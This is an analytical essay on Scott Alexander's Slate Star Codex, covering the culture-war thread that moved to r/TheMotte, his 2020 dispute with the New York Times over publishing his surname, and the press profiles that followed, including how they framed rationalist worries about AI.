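Alexander argued in the 2019 post that abuse is easy to remove from a comment section, but that civil defenses of opinions most readers find repellent are harder to deal with. A moderator who enforces fair rules about conduct has no reason to delete these comments, and the host's enemies can quote them endlessly. A taboo opinion might make up only 1% of the comments and still be all that outsiders hear about. He thought this was the real reason newspapers had been closing their comment sections.

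By Alexander's account, critics first said that homophobes and neo-Nazis dominated the thread, then made similar claims about the forum, the blog's whole readership, and finally him. He replied that he was a "pro-gay Jew" who had lost distant relatives in the Holocaust and almost always voted for Democrats. When his post about mathematics and eating corn became popular on a mathematics forum, someone objected that it came from a neo-Nazi site, and the discussion turned into an argument about whether anyone should link to him.

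Some people posted Scott Alexander's real name on Twitter and told his friends to drop him. Someone offered money for information that would discredit him, and someone else posed as a patient and phoned the clinic where he worked to try to get him fired. He had what he called a nervous breakdown and shut himself away for a couple of weeks, although he kept working. He left names and links out of his account to avoid encouraging his harassers, and conceded that this made the story harder to prove. He also wrote that some of the hostility came from "my own bad opinions and my own bad judgment", and not from the thread.

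Another of Alexander's reasons concerned AI. People had threatened to use his bad reputation to discredit the causes he cared about most. Around the same time, he had come to think that the blog could contribute to work on AI, effective charity and the reform of science, and that this would be harder during a harassment campaign. So by late 2018 he expected the blog's reputation to affect how people received its arguments about AI. He doesn't mention anyone who had already changed their mind about AI because of the thread, so this is evidence that he feared such an effect, not that it occurred.

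Two readers discussed the same problem in the comments under the Slate Star Codex post. Viliam thought most people judge an idea by the status of whoever voices it. The example was worry about superhuman AI, which had seemed silly when Yudkowsky raised it and became a serious topic overnight when Elon Musk did. LadyJane answered that Musk's record of success in technology was a sensible reason to listen to him on the subject. If Viliam was right, a scandal about a forum could seriously damage the credibility of a warning about AI. On LadyJane's view, it should do little damage, because a forum's arguments about race have no bearing on anyone's record in technology.

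In October 2018 Alexander asked some of the moderators to move the thread to a forum without the blog's name. One of them, a college teacher, felt that the association put his own job at risk. Those who ran the thread were strongly opposed. Nine senior moderators and others with a stake in the forum voted 5 to 4 to close the thread, then took three months to work out the details. Three moderators then opened a new forum, r/TheMotte, where the top post had 4,243 comments after a week.

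### Aaronson's defence

Aaronson was one of the friends who had advised Alexander to separate himself from the thread. In *De-sneering my life* (2019), published five days after Alexander's post, Aaronson congratulated him on doing so. He argued that nobody had lost any freedom of speech, since the thread was continuing elsewhere, and that SneerClub's members had lost their best material for attacking Alexander. Aaronson had spent hours a week reading SneerClub's posts and had recently stopped for good.

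After some hours reading the thread, he had found racist, misogynist and homophobic comments, but about half the time someone further down had calmly argued against them. He thought this was rare enough online to be worth preserving. He also pointed out that nobody infers that Reddit's or YouTube's executives secretly agree with the racist comments they fail to delete.

A reader who had joined SneerClub replied that Reddit is a platform while r/slatestarcodex was a community, which people may reasonably hold to a higher standard. This weakens the comparison, because members of a community know its regulars, reward some with approval and can ask others to leave. What they tolerate is therefore better evidence about them than a stray comment is about YouTube. It is still better evidence about the members who voted than about Alexander, who was seldom there.

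Aaronson also argued that ridicule had failed to stop Hitler and Trump, so open debate deserved a try. The failure of ridicule doesn't show that debate would have worked, and sad anon had already tried debating. "We lost that debate," sad anon wrote, because the racists outnumbered their opponents and had unlimited time. As other liberals left, those who stayed were even more outnumbered. Aaronson wondered whether readers like sad anon had sought out the comments that upset them, as he had done with SneerClub. He admitted he did not know how to reconcile their reports with the survey.

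### Was it a recruiting ground?

If white nationalists were winning arguments in the thread, they may also have been winning converts. Some evidence comes from *McInnes, Molyneux, and 4chan* (2018), by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors American extremists. In March 2018, 74 users of The Right Stuff, a white nationalist forum, described how they came to their views. This process had happened almost entirely online, and many credited milder right-wing figures, such as Gavin McInnes, with introducing them to committed white nationalists.

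Marcus Mann later drew a network of these paths for 44 people. Slate Star Codex appeared in one person's path, according to a post in the *r/SneerClub archives* by someone who had expected to find the blog in the network.

One mention in 44 stories is evidence against the idea that the blog or its forum was an important route into white nationalism. But the sample is small, and the people in it chose to tell their stories. The blog also had far fewer readers than a site like 4chan had users, so even a single mention could mean that it converted people at a similar rate. A survey of committed white nationalists would also miss anyone who came to believe in HBD through the thread but did not become a white nationalist.

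The people who complained under Aaronson's post had moved in the opposite direction. Sad anon came to the blog through "Untitled", which they admired, then read the thread and ended up at SneerClub. Another participant never accepted the arguments for racial inferiority, but was worn down by seeing them repeated every week and also left for SneerClub. These few accounts come from people with a grievance, but they suggest that the thread drove away some of its left-wing members, which would have moved it to the right even if nobody had changed their mind.

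### The Motte

The subreddit r/TheMotte takes its name from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, falls back on a modest one that is easier to defend. In a medieval castle, the motte was the stone keep on a mound to which defenders retreated. The subreddit's founders asked members to always keep to claims they could defend, and to test their ideas on people whose biases differed from their own.

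The forum soon split. *Thought this would be useful*, a member's short history, lists several offshoots and attributes most of them to disagreements about how to argue. Members of CultureWarRoundup leaned further right but mainly wanted a different style of engagement. Data Secrets Lox began in the summer of 2020, and its first members were mostly readers of the blog's open threads and of r/slatestarcodex.

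TheSchism, also founded in 2020, was openly political. In the discussion of *With TracingWoodgrains*, an interview with one of its founders, a member recalled how it started. During that year's riots, some members had written that they no longer wanted to share a country with the other side, and others had called criminals "scum" and "rabid dogs". TracingWoodgrains, one of the forum's best-regarded left-of-centre writers, objected and set up TheSchism with another user. Another member complained that TracingWoodgrains had tried to take all the left-of-centre users along. Someone who identified as far right worried about The Motte's "inability to retain quality centrist and left-of-center members".

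In autumn 2022 The Motte's moderators left Reddit for a site of their own. In *Community fission*, a set of class slides about groups that have left Reddit, Reagle quotes one moderator, ZorbaTHut, explaining why. Reddit had removed a comment about the meaning of various types of parentheses, presumably including the triple ones that antisemites put around Jewish names, and ZorbaTHut thought the community would not survive there. Reagle also quotes the researcher Savvas Zannettou, who found that users of a pro-Trump forum became more active and more toxic after a similar move. The two forums had very different rules, so The Motte may not have changed in the same way.

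Some former users of The Motte thought the forum had gone badly wrong. In 2023 a post called "The Motte Postmortem" appeared on r/slatestarcodex, and members of The Motte debated it at length. Many dismissed it as the complaint of left-wingers who were not used to defending their opinions. One thought the forum had been worse in 2020 and early 2021 and had since recovered. Another blamed newcomers with fringe opinions who made outlandish claims without evidence and would not argue in good faith.

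Others conceded much of the criticism. One went through the posts then at the top of the weekly thread and found them mostly right-wing and mostly unchallenged. This member wrote that people had once fought the culture war in the thread but now commented on a war going on elsewhere. Another had grown bored with posts about Jews and the Holocaust and proposed a quota on them. A Holocaust denier objected that The Motte was "basically the only space of this kind" that did not ban the subject, then spent much of the discussion denying that the gas chambers had existed. Several members argued against him, one of them citing the history of the Łódź ghetto, and a moderator condemned the denier.

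The most reflective contribution came from a member who held what he called scandalizing views on race. He had never been banned, and he acknowledged that a black visitor might be frightened to see people treat his arguments as normal. He traced his break with the left to his time among student activists, whose contempt for white people had shocked him.

The Motte's politics are poor evidence of the blog's. By 2023 Alexander had not been connected with the forum for four years, and its members had moved twice, first away from his readers and then away from Reddit. Those who stayed on r/slatestarcodex were also his readers, and members of The Motte complained that left-wingers had gained control there. If The Motte's politics show what kind of people the blog attracted, r/slatestarcodex's should too, but they would suggest the opposite. The difference comes mainly from what each forum's moderators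 allowed. The Motte is better evidence about the old thread's rules, because it kept them and the departures that sad anon described in 2019 continued.

### Three civil libertarians and seven zillion witches

Alexander had explained how this happens in *Neutral vs Conservative: The Eternal Struggle* (May 2017), while the thread was still running. He argued that a community founded on the promise never to hunt witches will end up with about "three principled civil libertarians and seven zillion witches". His example was Voat, a copy of Reddit built by people who were angry that Reddit had banned some of its most offensive users, and who promised to welcome everyone. Voat attracted a few ordinary users, who joined out of curiosity or principle, and practically everyone Reddit had thrown out. It was nothing like the old Reddit, even though its rules were much the same.

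An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a site has 1,000,000 users, and 1% of them, or 10,000, hold a view that its moderators ban. Someone then opens a permissive forum. It draws 10% of the people who hold the banned view, or 1,000, because they have nowhere else to discuss it. Most of the other 990,000 users don't need it, so only 0.1% of them join, or 990. About half of the forum's members now hold the banned view, compared with 1% on the original site, even though nobody has changed their mind. If a third of the 990 then tire of the argument and leave, the share rises to about 60%.

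Now suppose the original site had never banned the view. Its holders would have no special reason to move, so 0.1% of them, or 10 people, would join the new forum and make up 1% of its members. The founder's opinions and rules are the same in both cases. The original site's ban raises the share of members who hold the view from 1% to 50%, so that share is a poor guide to what the founder believes.

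A forum's membership is some guide to its founder's views, since someone who secretly held the view would have an extra motive to open such a forum and might quietly favour people who agreed. Critics could show this better by comparing how the moderators treated similar offences from opposite sides than by counting members. The old thread also differed from the example. Its founders wanted to keep political arguments out of the way, not to shelter people banned elsewhere, and in Alexander's survey the alt-right made up 7% of participants, far from half.

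It is harder to say how much responsibility a host bears for trouble he can foresee. Alexander wrote the standard account of the mechanism, and he recalled that he had expected the thread to go badly. He objected to the word "hosting", since he had neither created nor owned the forum and was only an honorary moderator. But the forum used his blog's name and drew on his readers, and the thread closed after he asked for it to, so he evidently had a good deal of influence. He could have asked sooner, or pressed for stricter rules on race.

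Alexander's defence is that the thread's benefits outweighed its harms, because people of very different politics could talk there and occasionally change their minds. That is a reasonable position for someone who has weighed both sides, but Alexander had weighed the benefits more carefully than the harms. He seldom read the thread and, after a few small checks, lost interest in arguing about its bias. He therefore bears some responsibility for the hearing that white nationalists got there, but his misjudgment of the forum is not evidence that he agreed with them.

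Alexander continued to direct readers to the thread after it moved. He ended his 2019 post by advertising r/TheMotte as a "final middle-finger" to the people who had driven it out. One of Aaronson's commenters complained that Alexander was helping the community grow while giving up any attempt to restrain it. When The Motte left Reddit in 2022, Alexander gave readers the new address in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 244*. He included the forum's own description and did not mention the complaints.

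## The deleted blog and the New Yorker profile, 2020

The New York Times took an interest in Slate Star Codex in 2020 after one of the blog's readers told Cade Metz, a technology reporter, that it would make a good story. In early June Metz wrote to one rationalist with questions about the community and its overlap with Silicon Valley, without mentioning the blog. Metz also approached Scott Aaronson, whom he knew from reporting on quantum computing, and Aaronson spent many hours answering his questions and suggesting people to interview.

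*A grand anticlimax* (Aaronson, 2021) reports that Metz said he wanted to write the piece partly because of the rationalists' early warnings about Covid-19. Aaronson later pointed out that readers who knew the group had been right about one neglected danger might have taken its worries about the distant future more seriously. The original idea for the story therefore included a reason to trust the rationalists that was based on their record, not their politics.

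Metz contacted several of Alexander's friends and a former girlfriend, and then Alexander, who agreed to talk off the record. Alexander (2020) told his readers that Metz had promised a mostly positive article about how the blog was a gathering place for people in technology and had been ahead of most people on the coronavirus. But Metz had also discovered Alexander's surname and meant to print it. In Reason's *The New York Times's Inconsistent Standards Drove Slate Star Codex To Self-Cancel*, Alexander recalls that Metz "seemed understanding" but said his editor absolutely prohibited a version without the name.

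Alexander told the Times he would delete the blog unless it promised to leave out his real name, and gave it very little time to answer. He deleted the blog on the evening of Monday 22 June. "If there's no blog, there's no story," he wrote in the one post he left up, adding that otherwise the Times would at least have to discuss its own behaviour. He asked readers to complain politely to the paper's technology editor.

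### Whether to print the surname

The Times would not discuss an unpublished article. It said only that when it reports on "newsworthy or influential figures" it tries to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it can. The Desk (2020) quoted Corbett, the paper's standards editor, who had earlier explained how the Times weighs privacy against its chief goal, "to tell readers what we know". Corbett's examples of difficult cases included people worried about their safety, so the policy left room for an exception.

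Metz gave a fuller defence four years later to a rationalist blogger, ZMD, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. He argued that Alexander was influential enough to be worth writing about, and that a newspaper should withhold facts about such a person only for a very good reason, such as real danger in a war zone. Metz had found the surname in less than five minutes, and thought a newspaper that left out something so obvious would no longer serve its purpose. Alexander had said that publishing his surname would violate the ethics of psychiatry. Metz replied, "But that's his issue, not mine," reasoning that Alexander had chosen to be a popular blogger as well as a psychiatrist.

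Alexander gave three reasons for wanting the name left out. He had received death threats. His employer might decide that a well-known blogger was more trouble than he was worth. And psychotherapists try to reveal little about themselves, so that patients can project onto them feelings about a parent or a partner. After a patient asked one of his professors about a photograph of the professor's children, the professor took it home from the office and never displayed anything personal there again.

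The five-minute search does not resolve the concern about patients, because Metz started from the blog and looked for the surname, while a patient or an employer would start from the surname and might never find the blog. Alexander had left some older writing online under his full name so that casual searchers would find that instead. A Times article would have put the connection near the top of the search results for his name.

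His claim about safety was weaker. *Reason* was sympathetic to him but argued that he was being overdramatic, since people rarely carry out threats made online. In *Still Alive* he largely conceded this. He wrote that his anonymity let him feel safe and comfortable but "probably wasn't literally necessary" to keep him alive, and he felt bad about having recruited his readers for a crusade on false pretences. He still thought the paper should have to justify naming him, without his having to prove he would suffer. This was his main disagreement with Metz, who thought an influential person's name belongs in the story unless there is a strong reason to omit it.

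Alexander's supporters also accused the Times of inconsistency. It had recently profiled the socialist podcast Chapo Trap House and identified one host only by his pseudonym, Virgil Texas, although amateur sleuths could find his real name too. Reason attributed the difference to sloppiness, not political bias. Alexander came to a similar view after four Times journalists wrote to him with four different explanations of the paper's rules. He guessed that some editors followed a loose guideline more strictly than others did. The Virgil Texas case shows that the paper could print a profile without a legal name when it wanted to, but one example isn't enough to establish that it singled Alexander out.

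*Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?* (Jackson, 2020), published by the New Statesman, is one of the more careful outside accounts. Jackson noted that the Times had tightened its anonymity rules in 2016, but mainly to restrain sources who wanted to comment on others without being held to account, so the rules were poorly suited to the subject of a profile. The closest British parallel was NightJack, a police officer whose prizewinning blog ended after the London Times exposed him in 2009. Jackson thought that case was worse, because NightJack was revealing what police work was like and the newspaper had hacked his email. Jackson could not see why Alexander's surname was essential, but warned that almost everything known about the dispute came from Alexander, and that his defenders trusted him because they already knew his work.

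The Times had a reasonable general rule but never explained what the surname would add to this article, and it is hard to think of anything. Readers could judge Alexander's writing without it, and he had already told them his profession and his city.

### The campaign

Alexander's friends quickly organised a petition, *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, asking only that the Times respect his wish not to have his real name in the planned piece. ("Doxxing" means publishing someone's private details online.) According to the EA Forum announcement, *DontDoxScottAlexander.com*, the organisers joined forces with Sarah Haider and Tanner Greer, who had started their own petition. Steven Pinker and the start-up investor Paul Graham were among the first to sign, and more than 7,500 people eventually did.

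So many others cancelled their subscriptions that the paper's customer service agents began asking callers whether this was "about that blog thing". Some technology figures started refusing interviews with the Times. Hundreds or thousands of emails arrived in the technology editor's own inbox. Alexander had assumed an editor would have staff to sort through them, and later apologised.

Times employees were divided too. The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times* describes an argument on an internal message board with more than 2,000 members. Several technology and product employees asked why the paper was "doxxing" a blogger. Other staff replied that doxxing usually means exposing someone in order to encourage harassment, which they said nobody at the Times intended. They had a point about intention, but the effect on Alexander could have been much the same. The newsroom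 was already tense because earlier that month a staff revolt over an op-ed by Senator Tom Cotton had led to the opinion editor's departure.

Graham's support probably both helped Alexander and weakened his case. Journalists who wrote to Alexander to defend naming him argued that important people read his blog, and they most often gave Graham as the example. Alexander asked whether Graham was "some weird kind of basilisk", able to take away people's privacy by looking at them. He thought that if writers lost their anonymity because influential people read them, no blogger's anonymity would be safe.

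Balaji Srinivasan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had a larger quarrel with the press. He sent Alexander suggestions for dealing with journalists, which Alexander joked that the Geneva Convention ruled out. Srinivasan was soon fighting another Times reporter, Taylor Lorenz, over something unrelated to the blog. Boykis (2020) explains in *Away we go* that Lorenz had criticised social media posts in which the head of the luggage company Away complained about the media. Srinivasan attacked Lorenz on Twitter, discussed her with others on Clubhouse, an audio app popular with investors, and offered people bitcoin to make memes. The argument ran through the Fourth of July holiday. Investors and technology reporters would have been fighting that summer even if Alexander had not deleted his blog, but his case gave the investors a much more sympathetic victim than a chief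 executive whose employees had accused her of bullying.

Greer's February 2021 essay *The Framers and the Framed*, published on The Scholar's Stage, separates questions that people were conflating. One was whether it was right to expose Alexander, and another was whether new West Coast institutions should replace the old East Coast ones. Srinivasan had an interest in making a "no" to the first look like a "yes" to the second. Greer answered "no" to the first but did not think this settled the second.

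### Objections from effective altruists

Several prominent effective altruists signed the petition, including the philosopher Peter Singer. A few days after the deletion, someone who had run an effective altruist organisation wrote a long anonymous post objecting that members of the movement were defending a man who supported eugenics and white supremacy. The writer also accused Alexander's readers of harassing and threatening the journalists, and pointed out that the editor he had told them to contact was a woman of colour.

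The post was unpopular, and its evidence was uneven. The critic could quote Alexander saying that he liked both basic income guarantees and eugenics. Defenders replied that he meant voluntary choices by parents, such as screening embryos, and that in the same passage he said paying a basic income only to people who agreed to be sterilised was too close to coercion. But he went on to say that even this was probably better than the present system, which the defenders' reading doesn't explain. The post based its charge of white supremacy on what other people had written in forums associated with the blog. Its evidence of harassment by readers was a handful of tweets from obscure accounts, whereas Alexander had asked for politeness and most of the public response was polite.

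A milder objection came from a rationalist who thought it terrible that Alexander had been driven offline, but asked whether people who prided themselves on charity towards opponents were extending any to the Times. This person argued that rationalists had jumped to the conclusion that the paper was evil or selfish, when newspapers and bloggers might reasonably disagree about when to print a name. Others replied that the Times had given no reason for its position that they could interpret charitably. Another question was whether the dispute was effective altruism's business. One answer was that the blog had brought many people into the movement. In Alexander's latest survey, about 13% of his readers, some 1,600 people, called themselves effective altruists.

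### The New Yorker profile

The New Yorker published its own article on 9 July, before the Times had published one. *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media* (Lewis-Kraus, 2020) describes how a "controversial rationalist blogger" became "a mascot and martyr" in a struggle with the Times. Alexander need not have started or wanted that struggle to become its mascot. He had wanted to keep his surname out of a newspaper, and people with much older grievances against the press took up his cause.

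Lewis-Kraus discussed the politics in his profile, and Wikipedia cited it to explain why Alexander let neoreactionaries keep commenting. But the economist David Friedman, a regular in the blog's comments, thought the profile mainly criticized people in Silicon Valley who had overreacted. He called it perceptive and "reasonably fair" in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*.

The profile also left out Alexander's surname. A national magazine had published a long, critical article about him without it, which is the best evidence that the Times could have done the same.

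*Scooped* (de Marco, 2020) reports that reaction to the profile was mostly positive on the blog's Reddit forum and mixed on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Greer recalled that most of the blog's readers disagreed with parts of the profile but accepted it as fair journalism, and thought its criticisms were effective because Lewis-Kraus had done his research and understood what the movement was about, what sort of people it attracted and how it was really connected to the technology industry. Aaronson valued the profile for letting Alexander speak for a few uninterrupted sentences, so that readers could hear his humour and self-doubt for themselves.

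Most of this praise comes from people on Alexander's side of the dispute. Greer had helped to organise the petition and Aaronson was a friend. Both were writing after the Times had published its much less popular article, which may have made the New Yorker's look better. Friedman's opinion and the Reddit reaction date from July 2020, before that comparison was possible. Metz disagreed, telling ZMD that he didn't think the New Yorker had been fair to his point of view. Still, the reception is good evidence that rationalists don't treat all criticism as an attack, since they put up with a critical article from a writer who seemed to understand them and had not threatened to expose anyone.

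### How the story changed

Before June 2020, it wasn't obvious that a general newspaper needed to cover the blog. The journalist Elizabeth Spiers, whom Greer quotes, wrote that most people even at the Times did not know it existed. Quillette's *Scott Alexander, Philosopher King of the Weird People* (2021) similarly objects to the eventual article that a niche blogger who stops writing for a while and then starts again is hardly a subject for investigative reporting. The best argument for covering the blog was its audience. Matthew Yglesias (2021) disliked how the Times handled the subject, but thought it was interesting that an obscure blog had so many powerful readers, including well-known newspaper columnists and technology executives.

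Alexander deleted his blog to stop the story, but the deletion made that argument much stronger. Thousands of people signed a petition, famous investors joined in, and news outlets as far away as Slovakia and Russia reported on the dispute over his surname. Metz told ZMD that Alexander's influence had become clear during the reporting and "super clear after he deleted his blog".

Political writers soon took up the affair too. *When 'Boundary Policing' Becomes Intimidation* (2020), a commentary published two weeks later, presented it as the media stamping out "samizdat", the underground literature of the Soviet Union. Alexander rejected such theories. He thought the Times had planned a fairly boring article and had not set out to attack him. But people the paper had interviewed told him that its approach changed in the week after he deleted the blog. They said the first interviews had been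 mostly friendly, but reporters were now talking to people who hated him and asking leading questions about what he might have done wrong. He allowed that the change might have an innocent explanation, since deleting the blog made him look as if he had something to hide.

By September the Times had still told Alexander nothing, though it had approached an acquaintance of his for another interview in August. Strangers were posting his surname on Twitter to harass him. In an update on the old site, he wrote that keeping his anonymity was now "a losing battle" and that he had agreed with his employer to leave his job gradually.

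The dispute was about privacy and the press, and people could take Scott Alexander's side without believing anything he wrote about AI. Greer had defended the blog as a model of reasoned debate, but thought that asking people to give part of their income to stop "Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, looked like a grift. Greer wondered why the Times had attacked the rationalists for their comment threads instead of for that, and concluded that AI risk was too far outside the paper's usual stories for its journalists to notice.

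## The New York Times profile of February 2021

The New York Times published its profile of Slate Star Codex on 13 February 2021, about three weeks after Alexander had started blogging again under his own surname. Because his name was already public, the argument moved from whether the paper should name him to whether it had described his writing fairly. *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (Metz, 2021) called the blog "a window into the psyche of many tech leaders" in its subheading. Metz wrote that this mattered to outsiders because the decisions of technology companies eventually affect millions of people.

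Metz never states a conclusion about racism in the industry. Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, reconstructed one as a syllogism: influential people in Silicon Valley like the blog; the blog has published views on race and gender that progressives dislike; therefore Silicon Valley is a hotbed of racism and sexism. The conclusion doesn't follow, since people read a good deal that they disagree with. Metz could fairly reply that he never drew it, but he chose and ordered his examples in a way that invited readers to draw it, and most of the dispute is about those choices.

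### What the technology leaders read

There is good evidence that powerful people knew the blog. Sam Altman told Metz that it was essential reading among "the people inventing the future". Paul Graham had endorsed it, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, read it. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz followed it on Twitter, a much weaker sign of interest. Yglesias pointed out that Ezra Klein and Ross Douthat read it too, and that David Brooks had quoted Alexander in the Times. All three were Times columnists by then, so the same evidence would imply that the blog reveals how the paper's opinion writers think.

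Altman also phoned Metz back to talk about one essay, "I Can Tolerate Anything Except the Outgroup", from 2014. The essay divides Americans into a conservative Red Tribe and a liberal Blue Tribe, and argues that the Blues cannot stand the Reds despite claiming to be tolerant. Altman thought it had identified a real problem for entrepreneurs, who felt less free to explore unusual ideas while online crowds watched for sexism and racism. He recalled that people in the industry had talked about the essay a great deal. His account is the article's best evidence that the blog affected how people in technology thought about politics.

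Metz's summary leaves out some complicating details. The passage on the tribes, which Aaronson reprinted, is largely a joke about country music, arugula and Priuses. Alexander then mentions a "partly-formed" Grey Tribe of libertarian atheists who drink Soylent and read lots of blogs. Metz presented this as the tribe of Alexander and much of Silicon Valley, and added a belief in absolute free speech, which isn't on Alexander's list. Alexander also says the Greys can safely count as Blue most of the time. At the end of the essay, he admits that the Blues are his own outgroup and that this was why he had enjoyed attacking them.

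The article also called the blog the epicentre of the rationalist community, and used its commenters to show what the community was like. Alexander had warned against confusing the commenters with the community in Slate Star Codex's *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* (2019). In his survey, only 13% of the blog's commenters called themselves rationalists, and almost none of the rationalists he knew in person commented. He compared the two groups to a church picnic and a monastery. An offensive remark in the comments is therefore poor evidence about the people who work on the dangers of AI.

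### How the article presented the fear of AI

Metz discussed AI mainly as history. He traced the blog's origins to Yudkowsky, a "polemicist and self-described A.I. researcher" who believed that intelligent machines could destroy humanity. Metz remarked that this fear would be familiar to anyone who had seen science-fiction films, then described how it had helped create two leading laboratories. Peter Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, and in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced him to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Thiel's backing. Elon Musk, who shared the fear, helped start OpenAI as a competitor. Both laboratories hired rationalists, and Metz concluded that both had in many ways grown out of the movement.

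This history is broadly accurate, and it explains better than anything else in the article why the rationalists mattered to the industry. Slate Star Codex played no part in it, having launched more than two years after Thiel met DeepMind's founders.

Aaronson objected to the tone of Metz's passage on Hassabis and Legg. Metz had written that the two thought AI could turn against humanity and that, "because they held this belief", they felt they were among the few people prepared to build it safely. Aaronson thought this made a concern for safety sound vaguely sinister, and proposed a sentence about lone voices urging care amid a mad rush to invest. His version is kinder but less informative, because people who feared AI did hurry to build it, and some of those who worry most about AI have complained about that.

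He had a better complaint about the description of Yudkowsky. "Self-described" implies that Yudkowsky lacks the usual credentials, which is true. But Metz did not add that recognised experts, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, credit Yudkowsky with a central role in AI safety. Readers would want to know both facts when deciding how far to trust him.

Metz didn't explain why anyone thinks a very capable machine might be dangerous, or quote a sceptic on why it wouldn't be. The remark about films comes closest to an argument about whether the fear is justified, but it shows only that the idea is old. He reported the belief as a fact about a group of people, much as he reported that some of them practised polyamory and lived in group houses. Readers could judge the belief only by who held it, and the article gave them plenty of reasons to find those people peculiar, including the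 quotation marks around "Bayesian reasoning".

He did treat other harms from AI as real. He wrote that laboratories were releasing chatbots and facial recognition systems that they knew could be biased against women and people of colour, and he connected this with a rationalist habit of asking why anyone should hold anything back. That connection is nearly the reverse of the truth, since rationalists are best known in AI for urging laboratories to be more careful.

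The article's mix of subjects seems to have confused at least one early reader. On the discussion site MetaFilter, where *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (Sokka shot first, 2021) drew 324 comments, elwoodwiles found the article hard to follow. This reader gathered that it was about a blog for people with "Engineer's Disease" whose supposedly rational ideas tended to be socially conservative, and finished, "But also AI?" Another commenter mentioned AI only as a source of discrimination.

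### Charles Murray

Two sentences in the profile caused the most anger. Metz wrote that in one post Alexander "aligned himself with Charles Murray", the political scientist who "proposed a link between race and I.Q." in *The Bell Curve* (1994). He added that in another post Alexander "pointed out" that Murray believes Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people." Each sentence is true, but together they suggest that Alexander shares Murray's view of race.

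The show notes for *Patrons Only*, a podcast episode co-hosted by the journalist Jesse Singal, identify the two posts. Alexander wrote them thirteen months apart, on different subjects.

The first, from May 2016, discusses three articles on poverty. Alexander doubted that anyone could teach a 55-year-old Kentucky trucker to write software. He wrote that Murray was the only public figure he could think of who shared his position. Murray's solution was to guarantee everyone a basic income, and Alexander added, "I guess that's mine too." The paragraph about Murray doesn't mention race. Alexander quoted it in his statement on the Times article and called the paper's use of it a "weirdly brazen type of falsehood".

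But Alexander understated what he had agreed with. In his statement, he said it was only that telling poor people to "learn to code" is not a compassionate or sufficient response to poverty. In the original paragraph, he also wrote that neither he nor Murray "would dare reduce all class differences to heredity", which implies that both attributed some of those differences to heredity. He added that Murray was probably not too hopeful about the trucker's children either. Aaronson, defending him, called the position "hereditarian leftism", the view that some people are poor partly because of the abilities they were born with, so society should support them instead of telling them to retrain. Inherited intelligence and social class are the main subject of *The Bell Curve*, and much of the book isn't about race. Alexander was therefore closer to Murray's book than he acknowledged, though not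 to the part Metz mentioned.

The second post, Slate Star Codex's *Against Murderism*, appeared in June 2017 and is about the word "racism". Alexander says people use it for an irrational hatred of some race, for a belief that a race is inferior, and for anything that harms minorities, whatever the motive. He thinks they usually mean the first, and Murray is one of his examples. Some critics want Murray's claim about genetics suppressed even if it is true, because people could use it to justify racism. Alexander argues that these critics must mean hatred, because if racism just meant believing the claim, they would be worried that a belief might justify itself, which makes no sense. The seven words Metz quoted come from this example, in which Alexander doesn't say whether Murray is right.

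The same post opens with a more relevant passage, a quiz about six invented people. One of them, Dan, is a Democrat and a member of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. He reads *The Bell Curve*, looks up the arguments on both sides and the opinions of experts, and decides that there probably is a genetic difference between races. He tells nobody, for fear that others would use it to justify racism, and carries on with his anti-racist work. Alexander asks whether Dan is racist, and in the rest of the post he leans towards no. Metz could have quoted this to show that Alexander did not think the belief shameful in itself, which is a serious disagreement with most Times readers. The quotation would not have shown that Alexander held the belief himself, and a leaked email bearing on that question appeared only after the article.

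In a March 2024 interview, the blogger Zack Davis (ZMD) raised the Murray passage with Metz and accused him of guilt by association. Metz agreed that a writer can cite someone on one subject without sharing all of that person's views, but maintained that what he had written was true and open to different interpretations. He said that Alexander and the people around him often discussed race and intelligence and tended to avoid addressing the subject directly. Metz also said he had done much more reporting than appeared in the article. He saw some irony in the complaint because the people who thought he should have avoided the topic also thought one should always be able to discuss it.

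That reporting may well have been sound, and it could have supported a paragraph saying that Alexander often wrote about race and intelligence and was evasive about his own opinion. But it doesn't justify the paragraph Metz published, because readers could check only the two posts, and neither supports the impression he created by putting them side by side. Alexander's reason for supporting a basic income was about middle-aged truckers, even if Murray's case for one rests partly on his views about race. A reader commenting on Alexander's statement at Astral Codex Ten suggested a small change that would have fixed the paragraph, which was to say that Alexander aligned himself with the controversial Murray in a post "regarding generational poverty".

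Yglesias found the choice of Murray odd because Alexander had written much more provocative things about race. He cited Alexander's calculation of what each of the five million people who took part in the Black Lives Matter campaign on Twitter could achieve. If the campaign stopped the police from ever harming another unarmed black person, it would save 100 lives a year, or 2,000 over twenty years, which is 1/2,500 of a life per participant. Alexander said that anyone could do as much by giving a dollar to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some readers will find this callous and others admirable, but it is at least an opinion he presented as his own.

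### Feminism and women in technology

Metz wrote that Alexander had described "some feminists as something close to Voldemort", the villain of the Harry Potter books. RationalWiki's editors quote the same joke, which dates from 2014. Alexander replied that he had meant particular feminists, whom he accused of taunting people until they were traumatised and suicidal, and that lots of other feminists were great. By 2017 he had crossed the line out and asked people to stop quoting it out of context. Metz mentioned none of this, and readers would want to know that a writer had withdrawn a remark. But "some feminists" is milder than the original joke, which was about feminism in general. Metz defended the Murray passage by saying that his words were accurate, and that defence is more convincing here.

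The article gave more space to a 2017 essay, "Gender Imbalances Are Mostly Not Due To Offensive Attitudes". Alexander began with the narrow assumption that libertarianism attracts few women because it tolerates offensive men. He went on to argue that computing and mathematics are mostly male because fewer women are interested in them, and Metz reported this correctly. A note at the top of the post now refers readers to a more thorough one, "Contra Grant On Exaggerated Differences", in which Alexander agrees that men and women do not differ in mathematical ability at the levels under discussion. He repeated this in his statement, adding that high school computer science classes are already about 80% male, the same share as at the big technology companies.

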